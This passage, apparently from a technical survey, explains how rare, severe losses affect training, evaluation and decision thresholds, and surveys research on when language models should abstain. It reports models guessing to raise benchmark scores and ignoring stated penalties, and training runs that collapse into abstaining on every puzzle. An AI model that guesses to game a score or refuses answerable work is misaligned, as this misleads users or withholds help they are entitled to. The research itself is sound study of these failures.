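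*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measured the severity of an image classifier's mistake by how far up WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, one has to go to find a category that covers both the right label and the predicted one. Across well-known networks from several years, the number of mistakes had fallen a lot, but the severity of those that remained had hardly changed.

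Bertinetto and colleagues point out that a driverless car does more harm by mistaking a person for a tree than by mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But their measure rates the first mistake as less severe, because WordNet classes people and trees as organisms and lampposts as artefacts. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) showed that the averaging can also mislead, because it covers only the cases that the model gets wrong. A model with ten mistakes of severity 10 has an average severity of 10. If it makes ten further mistakes of severity 1, the average drops to 5.5 although the total harm has gone up. Several methods had improved their scores largely by adding mild mistakes like these, and plain cross-entropy turned out to be close to the best. Expected loss avoids this problem because it averages over all cases, including the correct ones.

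Medical evaluators have started to grade harm directly. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of requests from general physicians to specialists, in which experts rated how much harm each possible recommendation could do. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises the results for 24 AI systems, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A score based only on whether the system's statements were true would miss most of these severe errors.

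Tests of language models have often used the 0–1 loss implicitly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that many influential benchmarks give no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. The classical remedy is to score a right answer +1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 90% for $\lambda=9$.

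Training on that score may still push a model towards answering nothing, even though the best policy under the score is to answer whenever the model is confident enough. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that at first answers nearly every question and loses points by doing so. Training lowers its probability of answering, and as that probability approaches zero, so does the training signal that could raise it again.

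### What a finite sample can miss

Now suppose that the loss does record the true costs. If each case is a failure with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ cases contain no failures is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

When the failure rate $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a log of 10,000 checks has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The log needs about $3/p$ checks, or 30,000, for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

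It takes far more to estimate the expected loss accurately. The number of failures in the log has a mean of $np$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$, so the estimated failure rate has a typical relative error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

If every failure has the same loss, the estimated loss from failures has the same relative error as the estimated failure rate. Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 expected failures, or a million cases at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If some failures are much worse than others, with a standard deviation of loss per failure twice the mean, the same accuracy takes five million cases.

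The sample mean is unbiased, but the estimate from a single log can still be far from the expected loss. With 1,000 checks and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss of never alarming is 0.1. The estimate from the log is 0 about 90% of the time and at least 1 otherwise. It equals 0.1 only when averaged over all possible logs.

Neural networks have a similar problem during training. Each small batch of training cases gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 40 batches of 256 cases contains a failure. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compared the usual estimate with one that keeps only the contributions of the rare cases. If ordinary cases contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and under a further simplifying assumption, both estimates are unbiased, but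 the usual one has at least $1/p$ times the variance of the other, where $p$ is the failure rate. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

The assumption about ordinary cases suits their example, training simulated traffic to provoke dangerous situations, better than it suits most classifiers. Their other observation, that a car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from as it gets safer, applies more widely. They add that ordinary objects can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in driving data, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

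Learning to handle a rare case may take far fewer examples than measuring how often it occurs. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, use the example of a face detector that has to reject a watermelon. Typical pictures are enough to teach it about eyes, noses and mouths, and a few odd ones may then teach it which combinations make a face. But a low average loss doesn't show that the detector has learned this. If odd pictures are 0.5% of the data, a detector with an average error of 1% may be wrong about all of them.

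### The alarm with 1,000 training cases

In the alarm example without a sensor, if more than 1 in 1,001 logged checks are failures, ERM selects the rule that always sounds the alarm, so one failure in 1,000 checks is enough.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.002. The expected loss per check is 2.0 for never alarming and 0.998 for always alarming, so the alarm should sound. But the probability that the log contains no failures is $0.998^{1000}$, or 13.5%, and ERM then never alarms. At the good batch's rate of 0.0001, ERM makes the opposite mistake and alarms needlessly after the 9.5% of logs that contain a failure.

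| Checks in the log | Rate 0.002: ERM wrongly never alarms | Rate 0.0001: ERM wrongly always alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | less than 0.0001% |

With a short log, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) usually leads to too little caution, but sometimes a single chance failure leads to far too much. With 10,000 checks, both errors are uncommon.

More severe failures require a longer log, because they can be rarer and still be worth preventing. Suppose that a missed failure has a loss of a million instead of 1,000, and the failure rate is 0.0001. Never alarming then has an expected loss of 100 per check, against about 1 for always alarming. Yet about 90% of logs with 1,000 checks contain no failures, and ERM still chooses never to alarm when trained on them. The chance of this mistake, multiplied by its extra loss, is about 90 per check.

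### Trimming extreme losses

When a log does contain a disaster, the usual statistical advice may be to reduce its influence. If losses have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are not extremely rare, a single large loss can pull the sample mean far from the true mean. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) therefore replaces the mean in ERM with an estimate that is less sensitive to extreme values. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, study a simpler method that discards the most extreme values before averaging. Trimming also protects against corrupted data, and in their experiments on synthetic data, trimmed regression often did better than ordinary least squares.

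These methods can be disastrous when the extreme values are genuine losses. Suppose a log of 10,000 checks contains 15 failures. Never alarming has a mean loss of 1.5 and always alarming has 0.9985, so ERM correctly selects always alarming. If the operator first discards the largest 0.1% of the losses under each policy, never alarming loses ten of its 15 failures. Its mean loss falls to 0.50, while that of always alarming hardly changes, so ERM now selects never alarming. Another robust method, median-of-means, splits the log into groups and takes the median of the group averages. With 100 groups, at most 15 contain a failure, so the estimated loss of never alarming is zero.

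The guarantees for such estimators don't rule this out. Holland and Tanabe give the standard form, an error of at most

$$a\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss and $a$ is a constant. For 1,000 checks at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, $\sigma$ is about 10, and with $a=1$ the bound at 95% confidence is 0.55. The true expected loss of never alarming is 0.1, so an estimate of zero is well within the bound.

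Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, object that such guarantees treat overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas decision-makers are harmed mainly by overly optimistic estimates. They study rewards that can't fall below zero. Capping a very large reward lowers the estimated mean, which is cautious. The same method may be unsafe for estimating losses, because capping a very large loss lowers the estimated mean loss and makes a dangerous policy look better.

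Trimming is still reasonable if the largest values are mostly recording errors, but a loss's size doesn't show whether it is an error or a real disaster. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) tries to handle both by trimming and reweighting the cases, but the trimming still keeps the smallest losses first. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) warns that removing the most suspicious values can remove genuine ones and raise the rate of false detections. It proposes checking a limited number of labels before discarding anything. This seems better for rare failures, since there are few extreme cases to check and each one matters a lot.

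### New conditions and many more uses

A longer log doesn't help if the deployment distribution is different. Suppose an operator has ten million checks of old machines, which fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and then installs new ones that fail at a rate of 1 in 500. The expected loss for silence estimated from the log is almost exactly 0.1, but for the new machines it is 2.0. Reweighting old cases to resemble new ones can correct some shifts if the operator knows how the machines differ and the old log contains the relevant kinds of failure.

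Scale causes trouble even when the distribution stays the same. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, then all $N$ uses go well with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for 100 uses, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They use a version of the formula that gives each query its own failure probability, and they forecast the riskiest queries from small tests. A test of 1,000 queries could easily find no failures even if the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses.

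When losses add up across uses, the expected total over $N$ uses is $N$ times the expected loss per use. The policy with the lowest expected loss for one use therefore also has the lowest for a billion, so scale alone is no reason to reject expected loss as an objective. The number of uses matters more when even one failure is unacceptable. Keeping the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion per use.

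Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once. He scores a learning algorithm on two numbers, its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if none occurs. Assigning catastrophes an infinite loss would not distinguish a one-half chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-billion chance, because any policy with some chance of catastrophe would have an infinite expected loss. His model assumes that some policy can avoid catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that this assumption fails if the environment can produce a catastrophic outcome regardless of what the system does.

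### Is safety more than a low expected loss?

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, argues that expected loss leaves out part of what engineers mean by safety. Under his definition, which draws on work by the philosopher Niklas Möller and others, making a system safer means reducing both expected harm and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes, the uncertainty that more knowledge could in principle remove. Möller (2012), in *The Concepts of Risk and Safety*, discusses the common claim that expected severity is the correct measure of risk, and treats epistemic uncertainty as an additional aspect.

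Varshney thinks minimising average loss is enough for choosing news stories or compressing video, but not for medical diagnosis, lending or prison sentencing. He argues that training losses are abstract measures of error, and that the training data may come from the wrong distribution or contain no examples from whole regions of inputs. He adds that a model may handle only a few cases, so its actual average loss can be much higher than the expected loss.

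The obvious reply to Varshney's complaints is to use a better loss and a prior, but how well this works depends on the complaint. Varshney mentions that some decision theorists think probability can capture every kind of uncertainty. He still distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty, but doesn't argue against their view.

The reply is right about costs. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, themselves suggest that a loss could include human costs and vary with the input. But someone still has to choose those costs, and a loan applicant, the lender and society would choose different ones. A driverless car also has too many possible outcomes for anyone to list.

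A prior can compensate for missing data, which ERM can't do. After a single check without a failure, ERM leaves the alarm silent. An operator who starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate estimates it as $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ clean checks, and so keeps alarming until the log reaches 1,000 of them. A prior can also prevent a needless alarm. If it has a mean of 1 in 10,000 and carries as much weight as 10,000 past checks, one failure in 1,000 new checks raises the estimate only to 2 in 11,000, and the alarm stays silent, which is correct if the prior was about right. However, operators with these two priors can act differently on the same log, and in a region with no data the estimate depends entirely on the prior.

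The objection based on small numbers of cases is weaker. A doctor who uses a model on ten patients may see much more harm than expected, or much less, but expected loss already counts both possibilities. Caring about the spread as well is risk aversion, which needs a separate argument.

That leaves uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose that one operator knows from ten million checks that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, and another has only a vague prior with the same mean. For both, staying silent has an expected loss of 0.5 and is the Bayes choice. Varshney would call the second system less safe. But a Bayesian would also treat the two differently if further testing were possible, since a test could show the second operator that the true rate is high enough to justify the alarm. The fairly narrow disagreement that remains is whether to accept a higher expected loss now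 because a probability is poorly known. The Bayesian reply is least convincing for failures that nobody has thought of, because a Bayesian can reserve some prior probability for them but can't use that prior to work out how large the losses would be or which action would prevent them.

For uncertain distributions, Varshney proposes limiting how much worse a model does than the best model for each possible state. By analogy with engineering, he measures this as either a safety margin, the difference between the two expected losses, or a safety factor, their ratio. The margin is the regret that Savage proposed to minimise. The two measures can lead to opposite choices when failures are rare. If the failure rate may be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, always alarming has a maximum regret of 1.0, against 9.0 for never alarming. As a ratio, however, always alarming can be 1,000 times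 as bad as the best policy, because never alarming has almost no expected loss at the lowest failure rate. Never alarming is at most about ten times as bad as the best policy. Minimising the largest safety factor therefore means choosing never alarming over always alarming, even though it misses every failure.

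## Should unequal costs enter the training loss or the decision rule?

A designer can build unequal costs into the training loss, so that the model learns to avoid the error with the higher cost. Or they can train the model to estimate probabilities and apply the costs only when the system has to act. If the model learned perfectly, both designs would lead to the same decisions. For models that learn imperfectly, applying the costs afterwards is usually the better default, but it requires accurate estimates near the probability at which the decision changes. For rare, severe losses, that probability can be very close to zero.

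### The cost threshold

In the alarm example, the alarm should sound once the probability of failure passes 1/1,001. More generally, if a false positive (a false alarm) costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative (a missed failure) costs $c_{FN}$, sounding the alarm at a failure probability of $p$ is at least as good as staying silent when

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP}\le p\,c_{FN}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

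*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The threshold then depends on how much worse each error is than the correct decision in the same case. If catching a failure in time still means repairs costing 200, a miss is only 800 worse than a catch, and the threshold rises to 1/801.

Elkan warns that people often write down costs that contradict each other. A well-known data set of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. The mistake would make the bank's accounts wrong, though in this case it doesn't change the threshold for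 refusing a loan. Measured from a fixed baseline, lending earns 1 if the customer repays and loses 5 if they default, while refusing earns 0, so a wrong refusal is still 1 worse than the right decision. Under both sets of costs, the bank should refuse when the probability of default is above 1 in 6.

The threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $5,000 transaction if it is above 2.3%.

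An inaccurate probability estimate raises the expected loss only if it falls on the opposite side of the decision threshold from the true probability. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (Kamalaruban and Williamson, 2018) scales the two costs to add up to 1, so that the threshold equals the cost of a false positive, $c$. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability for input $x$, the extra expected loss of an imperfect classifier is the average of $|\eta(x)-c|$ over all inputs, counting zero wherever the classifier makes the right decision. If a machine has a 30% chance of failure and the model estimates 2%, the alarm still sounds. If the true chance is 1 in 500 and the model estimates 1 in 5,000, the alarm does not sound, and the expected loss rises by about 1.0, the cost of a false alarm.

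### When the system may abstain

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining costs $d$. If the most likely answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected loss of $c(1-p)$, so the system should answer when

$$p\ge 1-\frac{d}{c}$$

Under Chow's rule, if a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as abstaining, a system should answer only when it is at least 99.9% sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) credits C. K. Chow's 1970 paper with formalising the trade-off between errors and abstentions.

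With unequal errors, abstention replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose the alarm system can refer a machine to a technician who is always right, and each referral adds a loss of 0.1. Staying silent has a lower expected loss than a referral when the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and sounding the alarm immediately has a lower expected loss when it is above 90%. Between those values, the system should call the technician. If a referral added a loss of more than 0.999, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of the other two actions never has a higher expected loss than that.

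The threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for benchmarks that deduct $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer is the same rule in other units, because a wrong answer there is $1+\lambda$ worse than a right one and abstaining is 1 worse. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, add a charge $C_R$ for refusing a question that has an answer. If an error costs $L$, the threshold becomes

$$p\ge\frac{L-C_R}{1+L}$$

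When the penalty for an error is 10, the confidence required to answer is 91% if refusing has no penalty and 73% if refusing has a penalty of 2. Some systems can also return a set of possible answers instead of committing to one.

### Numerical predictions

For a numerical prediction $\hat y$ of an outcome $y$, the simplest asymmetric loss charges $c_U$ for each unit of underestimation and $c_O$ for each unit of overestimation. This is the pinball loss. Let $F(\hat y)$ be the probability that the outcome is at or below the prediction. Raising the prediction slightly saves $c_U$ per unit whenever the outcome is higher and adds $c_O$ whenever it is lower, so the best prediction is where the two balance:

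$$c_O\,F(\hat y)=c_U\,\big(1-F(\hat y)\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(\hat y)=\frac{c_U}{c_U+c_O}$$

The best prediction is therefore a quantile. If each metre of missing height in a flood wall costs 1,000 times as much as each metre of excess height, the wall should reach the 99.9% quantile of flood heights. For a normal distribution, that is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A builder who minimises the average pinball loss on 1,000 recorded floods would build to the height of the highest one, so a single observation determines the wall's height.

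The LINEX loss, which the econometrician Arnold Zellner studied in 1986, grows roughly exponentially on one side and linearly on the other. With $\Delta=\hat y-y$,

$$L(\Delta)=e^{a\Delta}-a\Delta-1$$

Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$e^{a\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-ay}\big]=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat y=-\frac1a\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-ay}\big]$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $e^{-a\mu+a^2\sigma^2/2}$, so

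$$\hat y=\mu-\frac{a\sigma^2}{2}$$

A positive $a$ penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates and lowers the prediction, while a negative $a$ does the reverse. With $a=-2$ per metre, a flood forecast that is 2 metres too low has a loss of about 50, and one that is 2 metres too high has a loss of about 3. If the standard deviation is half a metre, the best forecast is 0.25 metres above the mean. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies this margin by four, whereas the pinball margin only doubles. If the distribution has a heavy enough upper tail, the expected LINEX loss is infinite for every forecast and can't be used to rank them, but the quantile still exists.

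Here too, the costs can be applied during training or afterwards. A model that estimates the whole distribution can supply the best prediction for any costs, while a model trained on pinball loss supplies only the quantile for one cost ratio. But training on pinball loss doesn't require assuming that the distribution has a particular shape, such as the bell curve, which might be badly wrong at the 99.9% quantile.

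Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, found that neither symmetric losses nor a fixed asymmetry worked well for forecasting financial returns. Returns over short periods average close to zero, so always forecasting zero gives a low squared error. In one simulation this error was 1.01, against 1.08 for noisy forecasts with real information about the direction of the market. A fixed asymmetry doesn't solve this problem because it only moves every forecast up or down. The researchers therefore designed a loss whose asymmetry grows with the size of the true return. In tests on Bitcoin prices, models trained on it predicted the direction of large movements better than models trained on standard losses. A model that estimated the probability of a rise might have solved the same problem without a new loss.

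### Why accurate probabilities are enough

A proper scoring rule is a loss that has its lowest expected value when the model reports the true probability. Cross-entropy is one. If the true probability of failure is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and its derivative is zero only at $p=q$. Squared error on probabilities has the same property. Ordinary training therefore already aims at the quantity that the cost threshold needs, even though the training loss doesn't contain the costs.

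The usual way to put costs into training is to multiply the loss on each failure by a weight $w$, such as 1,000. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive what this does to the best output. When the true probability is $q$, it becomes

$$\frac{wq}{wq+(1-q)}$$

For $w=1{,}000$ and $q=1/1{,}001$, the weighted model's output is one half. Sounding the alarm above one half on the weighted model is therefore the same policy as sounding it above 1/1,001 on an unweighted model. The weighted output is no longer a probability, but anyone who knows the weight can convert it back to one.

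Resampling has a similar effect. By a theorem of Elkan's, a learner with a built-in threshold of one half will use the threshold 1/1,001 if the designer keeps only one in 1,000 healthy cases. This discards 99.9% of the healthy cases in the log, so weighting seems preferable where the learner supports it.

Keeping probabilities separate from costs is more convenient when costs change. If a new safety rule raises the cost of a missed failure from 1,000 to 10,000, the operator only has to lower the threshold to 1/10,001. Probabilities can also be corrected for some changes in the failure rate. Suppose a sensor reading implies a failure probability of 1 in 2,000 for old machines, which fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000. New machines fail at a rate of 1 in 500, but the distribution of readings is unchanged among healthy machines and among failing ones. Elkan's correction multiplies the odds of failure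 by about 20, so the same reading now implies a probability of about 1 in 100, and the alarm should sound even at the original cost of 1,000.

Elkan recommended learning from the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. He argued that rebalancing does little for the standard methods of his time. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the number of cases in a class affects only its estimated frequency. Decision trees choose nearly the same splits whether or not the data are rebalanced. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found in one domain that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the costs all gave classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of false alarms. The three methods therefore offered the same trade-offs between missed failures and false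 alarms, and differed only in where on the curve their classifiers fell.

Autor and colleagues found that putting costs into the training of neural networks could make results worse. They trained networks to recognise conditions in chest X-rays and objects in small photographs, with one class in each experiment weighted 99 times as heavily as the others. One set of models used the weights in training. The other was trained with plain cross-entropy, and the weights were applied afterwards with the formula above. Both sets were compared on the weighted loss, which should have favoured weighted training, but the loss was lower when the weights were applied afterwards. For pneumonia, it averaged 0.749 over five runs, compared with 0.805 for weighted training, a reduction of 7%. The reduction was 1.4% to 6.2% for other X-ray findings and 27% for pictures of cats. The final decisions improved less,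 and for two of the X-ray findings they did not improve on average.

Their explanation is that weights reduce what a model gains by learning to tell cases apart. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.99 for a case with a 50% chance of pneumonia and 0.999 for a case with a 90% chance. Since these outputs hardly differ, telling the two cases apart barely lowers the loss.

For very small probabilities the effect reverses. With class weights of 99 to 1 that have the same total as equal weights, the benefit of telling two nearby probabilities apart is, by their formulas, about 4% of its usual size around one half but almost twice its usual size near zero. It equals its usual size at a probability of 1 in 100, which is also the cost threshold. Weighting could therefore help with rare failures, where the important distinctions are between small probabilities. The pneumonia result is some evidence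 against this, since pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training data and weighting still did worse. But Autor and colleagues didn't test cost ratios above 99 to 1.

### When training needs to know the costs

The argument for applying costs after training assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, its probabilities will be inaccurate for some inputs, and the training loss determines which ones.

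Suppose 1% of machines are about to fail, and a model can use only one fact about each machine to estimate its probability of failure, either whether it is old or whether it has a sealed casing. Half the machines are old, and 1.8% of the old ones are about to fail, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fifth of the machines have sealed casings and never fail, while 1.25% of the rest are about to fail.

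| Question | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with failures weighted 1,000 | Expected loss of the best alarm policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the machine old? | 0.0523 | 2.89 | 0.99 |
| Is the casing sealed? | 0.0538 | 2.83 | 0.79 |

Training with ordinary cross-entropy selects the question about age, because it separates high rates from low ones better overall. But both rates are above 1/1,001, so the alarm sounds for every machine whatever the answer. Asking about the casing spares a fifth of the machines a false alarm. Weighted training and directly minimising the cost of the decisions both select this question. A model that could ask both questions would avoid the conflict. Large neural networks have far fewer restrictions of this kind, and some fit their training data so closely that reweighting may hardly change them.

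Decision-focused learning trains a model to directly minimise the cost of the decisions based on its predictions. In each training step, the model makes its predictions, a program chooses the best action for them, and the loss is what that action costs given the true outcome. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the action unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and practical methods replace the true cost with a smoother substitute. Pfeffer and colleagues write that, in finance, the resulting objectives often fit only one way of constructing a portfolio. If the decision problem changes, the model may need retraining.

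Poor calibration in the tail is a more common problem than a one-question model. A model is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a probability of 1 in 500, about 1 in 500 are failures. If a model instead gives a probability of 1 in 5,000 to cases that fail at a rate of 1 in 500, the error adds only 0.003 to the expected cross-entropy of each such case but 1.0 to its expected cost, because the alarm doesn't go off. If these cases are 1% of the total, the average cross-entropy rises by 0.00003, which is too little to notice during training.

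An alternative to retraining with costs is to change the decision threshold. Elkan suggests finding a new threshold by experiment for naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat the features of a case as independent within each class. He notes that their probabilities are usually too extreme but rank cases in roughly the right order. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a common version of this method, which tries every possible threshold on validation data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This requires enough failures in the validation data, and it can't help if the model has lost the information needed to tell cases apart. Elkan gives the example of a decision-tree program that often prunes the tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare, so that every case gets the common label.

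### Telling a language model the costs

With a language model, a designer can also put the costs in the prompt and leave the model to apply them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested how well six small open models do this. They turned 200 cases from 20 data sets, in fields such as medicine, finance and equipment failure, into short descriptions. For each case, they first asked the models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning a decision. They then presented the same evidence with five pairs of error costs, with ratios from 10:1 to 1:10, and worded each decision in eight ways.

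When the models had to answer without showing their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted the probabilities themselves by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise, although the evidence was the same. Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions for three of the models. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned each model to repeat its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. With reasoning, those three models then got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong on familiar kinds of wording, but they did less well on new kinds.

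For a yes-or-no decision, a simpler remedy would be to ask the model for the probability before mentioning the costs, then have ordinary code compare it with the threshold. This would remove the contradictions but wouldn't make the probability more accurate. Yamin and colleagues measured only whether decisions matched the models' own beliefs, and the lowest threshold they tested was 9%, far above the alarm's 0.1%.

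Larger models have also failed to account for stated costs. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The prompts let the models abstain and stated penalties for wrong answers of up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the largest penalty, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 99% likely to be right. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With the 100-fold penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time would average about −9 points per question, whereas abstaining every time scores zero.

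The results for newer models are mixed. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions called for a refusal because they had false premises or lacked information. Language models set an error cost for each question by repeatedly judging which of four questions would have the worst consequences if answered badly. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators. The main score runs from 0 for the worst possible system to 1 for the best.

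| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Correct refusals | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave far more correct answers than GPT-5 but had a slightly lower utility score, because it also answered more questions that it should have refused. It did well in fields where the penalties for mistakes were small and lost more where they were large. Extended reasoning raised accuracy in all four models that Lei and colleagues tried, but it also made them refuse less often, and MiMo V2.5's utility score fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Since half the questions called for a refusal, the benchmark rewards caution more than a typical workload would. The rankings also change considerably if the penalty for an unnecessary refusal is 16 instead of 2.

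Prompts still made a difference. Without extra instructions, the four models in this part of the study answered more than 70% of the questions. Reminding Qwen3.7 Plus that it could refuse raised its utility score by 0.105, while telling it to consider the consequences of a mistake raised the score by only 0.004. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the instruction about consequences worked slightly better than the reminder. The models may be poor at judging the cost of a particular mistake, in which case it is safer for the designer to supply it.

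### Training a language model to abstain

The readiness to guess may come from training. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers often encourages guessing, just as the benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticised do. They instead gave a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, and trained a separate copy of a small model on logic puzzles for each of six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 20.

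Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained much more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for a period, then began answering most of them again. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. This was a failure of training, because a better policy existed. Abstaining on everything scores zero, whereas the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues evaluated it with a penalty of 20. The vanishing training signal that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes could explain the collapse.

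On harder mathematics problems with a larger model, raising the training penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Training with a penalty can work, at least when the penalty is moderate, but each model suits only a narrow range of penalties. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to a penalty given in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

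### Keeping the decision to abstain outside the model

The alternative is to let the model answer every question and have a separate component withhold answers that are probably wrong. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on three models and three sets of factual questions. It compares them at equal coverage (the same share of questions answered), because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

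TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain, had an advantage over filtering the original model's answers because it answered more accurately, which ordinary training can also teach. Zhang and colleagues separated this effect from the choice of which answers to withhold, and found that TruthRL chose about as well as a good filter. About 85% of the answers withheld by the filter were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL.

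They therefore trained the models only for accuracy and then added a filter, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. At equal coverage, the filtered answers had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods of training models to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model in the study; on the other two models, the filter was slightly worse on average. The filter's coverage could also be changed by adjusting its threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. This agrees with what Autor and colleagues found for image classifiers.

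Models' internal activity often contains information that their answers don't reflect. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified small groups of components in ten language models that push towards answering or abstaining. Even when they amplified the components that favour abstaining 1,000-fold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read these components' activity was right about whether to answer 12 percentage points more often than the models' own preferences were. But the study counted wrongly answering and wrongly abstaining as equally bad, so it doesn't show how well such a classifier would perform when one error is much worse.

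A separate filter can fail too if its probabilities are no longer accurate on a different set of questions. Terven and colleagues trained a filter for Qwen3-14B on a set of trivia questions and compared it with a simpler one based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On new questions from the same set, the model answered 31% with the trained filter and 20% with the simpler one, and its error rate on those answers was 14.5% rather than 23%. On a different set of questions, the trained filter still beat the simpler one but scored worse than always abstaining. Training the model itself, on only 504 questions, brought no consistent improvement.

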